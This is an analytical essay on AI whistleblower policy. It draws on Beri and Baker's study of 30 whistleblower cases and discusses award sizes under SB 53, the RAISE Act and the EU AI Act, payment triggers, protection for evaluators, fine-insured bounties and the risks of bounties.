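Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblower cases to advise governments on an AI whistleblower office. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 items of information.

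The figures are often ranges because some cases were unclear. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the range is 57% to 67%.

| Feature | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower worked for the organisation | At least 90% |
| The wrongdoing was continuing, not a single event | 80% |
| The whistleblower first reported it within a year of discovering it | At least 67% |
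| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Reporting helped the whistleblower's career | 17–30% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Social pressure was a deterrent | 47–77% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it leaves out those who kept quiet and most of those who were ignored. The researchers looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent but found too little to publish. The table therefore cannot show how people who report differ from those who don't, and it may understate how strongly fear and doubt keep people quiet.

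The cases are also famous, which probably explains why so few people had sought anonymity, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to end up on a list of notable ones. The sample of 30 is small too, and even if it were representative, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI program:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the sanction.
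2. Set sanctions high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicize the program through press releases and mandatory training.
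9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements by officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider a body that advises potential whistleblowers.

The advice is sensible, but the 30 cases support some of it better than the rest. Retaliation was common, and four people received death threats. The recommendation on payment relies mainly on other research and the SEC's record, since few people in the sample could have claimed a reward. Because AI whistleblowers may be giving up lucrative careers, Beri and Baker suggest paying them more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the sanctions are very large.

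They also judge that only one person in the sample, Harry Markopolos, might have acted just for money. That is an odd choice, because the SEC Inspector General argued that Markopolos had put forward the theory that could not earn a bounty.

Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on whistleblower policy for AI, Wu (2025), which takes a more theoretical approach than theirs.

### How much could an AI award be worth?

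The table shows what whistleblowers could receive if California, New York and the European Union paid them the same percentages as the SEC does. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for a later one. The EU AI Act limits fines to €15 million, or to 3% of worldwide revenue for companies with revenue above €500 million.

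| Maximum fine | 10% award | 30% award |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation: $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation: $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| EU AI Act, revenue up to €500 million: €15 million | €1.5 million | €4.5 million |
| EU AI Act, revenue of €5 billion: €150 million | €15 million | €45 million |

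The American awards look small next to the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. The largest award for a single SB 53 violation would be little more than half a year's median pay for an Anthropic engineer. If California also copied the SEC's requirement that sanctions exceed $1 million, a single violation could never earn an award.

For a tester with an expected loss of $800,000 in equity, as in the earlier example, a 1 in 5 chance of the $300,000 award is worth $60,000. That would change the decision only for someone who valued the moral satisfaction of reporting at between $740,000 and $800,000. Offsetting the whole loss would take a $4 million award, which would require a fine of about $13 million if the award were 30% of the fine, or $40 million if it were 10%. To reach even the smaller fine, California would have to prove 14 violations and impose the maximum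 fine for each.

The EU's fines are large enough to fund awards. For a developer with revenue of €5 billion, a tenth of the maximum fine would be €15 million, enough for an award of up to €4.5 million. But regulators seldom impose maximum fines, and a fine of 1% of the maximum would yield an award of between €150,000 and €450,000.

### What should trigger a payment?

A government would first have to decide what kind of report earns money.

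| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation of AI law | The developer fails to report a serious incident | A fine can pay for the award | Many dangers break no law |
| A false statement to a regulator | The developer hides five failed tests | Records can prove it, without agreement about the risk | The developer can avoid it by saying less |
| A serious danger | The developer monitors its tests poorly | Covers problems before they become incidents | Experts may disagree, and there may be no fine |

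Rewarding reports of false statements is the safest place to start, because it pays for facts that officials can check. It also makes formal evaluation more reliable, since anyone who has seen the results a developer hides could report it. These rewards work only if developers have to make statements to the regulator, such as reporting the result of every test they ran. The law could protect people who report other dangers without paying them.

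The size of the payment could depend on the fine, as it does at the SEC, or the law could fix it in advance. A fixed payment of $2 million would be easy for employees to understand and would remove the incentive to wait for the fine to grow. But it would be larger than the maximum fine for one SB 53 violation, so a company and an employee could profit by colluding. To prevent this, the law would also have to raise the fines.

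The money for awards could come from a levy on developers, because a new agency might win no cases for years. For example, if five developers each paid $4 million a year, the agency could spend $10 million a year on staff and have enough left for five awards of $2 million each.

Gitau and colleagues suggest a different way to raise what a whistleblower can recover, which is to let courts order a company that retaliates to hand over equity the employee would otherwise have waited years to receive. They think this would give employees a strong incentive to report, much like an SEC award. It needs no government fund, but it would pay only people who suffer retaliation, and the equity could lose much of its value if the report damages the company.

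### Receiving and checking reports

An AI agency would need a safer way to receive evidence than an ordinary web form. An employee could begin with a short description that contains no dangerous details, then meet a specialist with the right clearance. The agency could also pay employees for saying where evidence is, then use its legal powers to demand it from the company. Employees would then have less reason to copy confidential files, and a leak from the agency would do less harm.

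The agency would also need staff who can read test records and recognize an urgent tip within hours. Beri and Baker cite estimates that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people sorting its tips. An AI agency would probably get fewer tips from insiders than the SEC does, since fewer people work at AI developers, but it might still get thousands from members of the public worried about a chatbot.

A government institute such as AISI has suitable experts, but it may need developers' cooperation to test their models. Its staff might hesitate to pursue a tip if doing so could lead a developer to withdraw access, so a separate office should decide which tips to investigate.

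Employees may also want advice before they report anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets employees consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. This could filter out some mistaken concerns and help someone who has noticed something strange but does not know whether it matters.

### Should outside evaluators qualify?

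Outside evaluators may discover that a developer has reported their results selectively, or designed a test so that the model looks less capable than it is. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not cover these evaluators, so Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

There is a precedent for protecting whistleblowers who work outside the company. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's private contractors as well as its own staff.

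It is less clear whether evaluators should also get bounties. Finding problems is already part of their job, as it is for external auditors, and a developer might stop giving them access if they could earn millions by reporting it. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may not need the same rewards as other people. One compromise could be to protect evaluators from the start, but pay them only if they told the developer about the problem and the developer didn't correct the record within a set time, similar to the SEC's 120 days.

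The law should also cover reports about evaluators. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in evaluations that the same outside partner built, and AISI had an incident while testing another Anthropic model. An employee of a testing organisation may be the first to notice that a test is unsafe.

### Fine-insured bounties

A more radical design, called a fine-insured bounty, gives the whole fine to whoever reports the violation. Each developer has to buy insurance that guarantees payment of the fine even if the developer goes bankrupt.

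Suppose the fine for a violation is $500 million, and an insurer estimates that a developer has a 2% chance of having to pay it in a given year. Insurance would cost the developer at least $10 million a year. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1%, the developer would save about $5 million a year. The insurer would want to check those safeguards before lowering the price, so the bounty could lead to more evaluation.

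Paying the whole fine to the whistleblower also makes it harder for a company to buy silence. An employee who could earn the full $500 million by reporting would have no financial reason to accept less, and the company would have little reason to offer more.

But insurance makes it more tempting for a manager to arrange a violation and have a friend report it, because the $500 million would come from the insurer. The insurer could refuse to cover deliberate violations, but then whistleblowers would not be guaranteed payment in the worst cases. A better rule would make the insurer pay the whistleblower and then recover the money from the company.

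Such a large payment would also make fabricating evidence more tempting. It would solve the problem of small fines, but the system would still need a clear rule for developers to break, so it wouldn't address dangers that are legal.

### The case against an AI bounty

The greatest risk is that companies will become more secretive internally. Safety work depends on people telling colleagues about results that look wrong, as the team at OpenAI did in May. If any of those colleagues could earn millions from the information, a manager might show test results to three people instead of 30. Fewer people could then notice a problem, and the company could more easily identify anyone who reported it.

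Bounties might also lead companies to write less down. The two OpenAI employees put their warning in emails, which now make it hard to claim that executives did not know. Marcus (2026) predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the newspaper's story would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over the harm. Lawsuits already give executives a reason to prefer phone calls to email, and a bounty would strengthen that reason.

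The same problem could affect what developers publish. OpenAI admitted that it had missed early signals, and Anthropic disclosed an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed. Both companies would have had more reason to keep quiet if each admission could lead to a fine and a whistleblower's claim to a share of it. A law could reduce this risk by lowering the fine for companies that promptly report their own mistakes, though that would also shrink the award for an employee who reported the same mistake.

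Bounties could also weaken evaluation. Beri and Baker warn that companies could use a very generous program as an excuse to resist mandatory or voluntary audits. They suggest that the program cover only a few laws at first and expand gradually. The three people OpenAI fired already feared that the company would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. METR could spend six days at OpenAI only because the company invited it, so a government that introduces a bounty should first give evaluators a legal right to the access they need.
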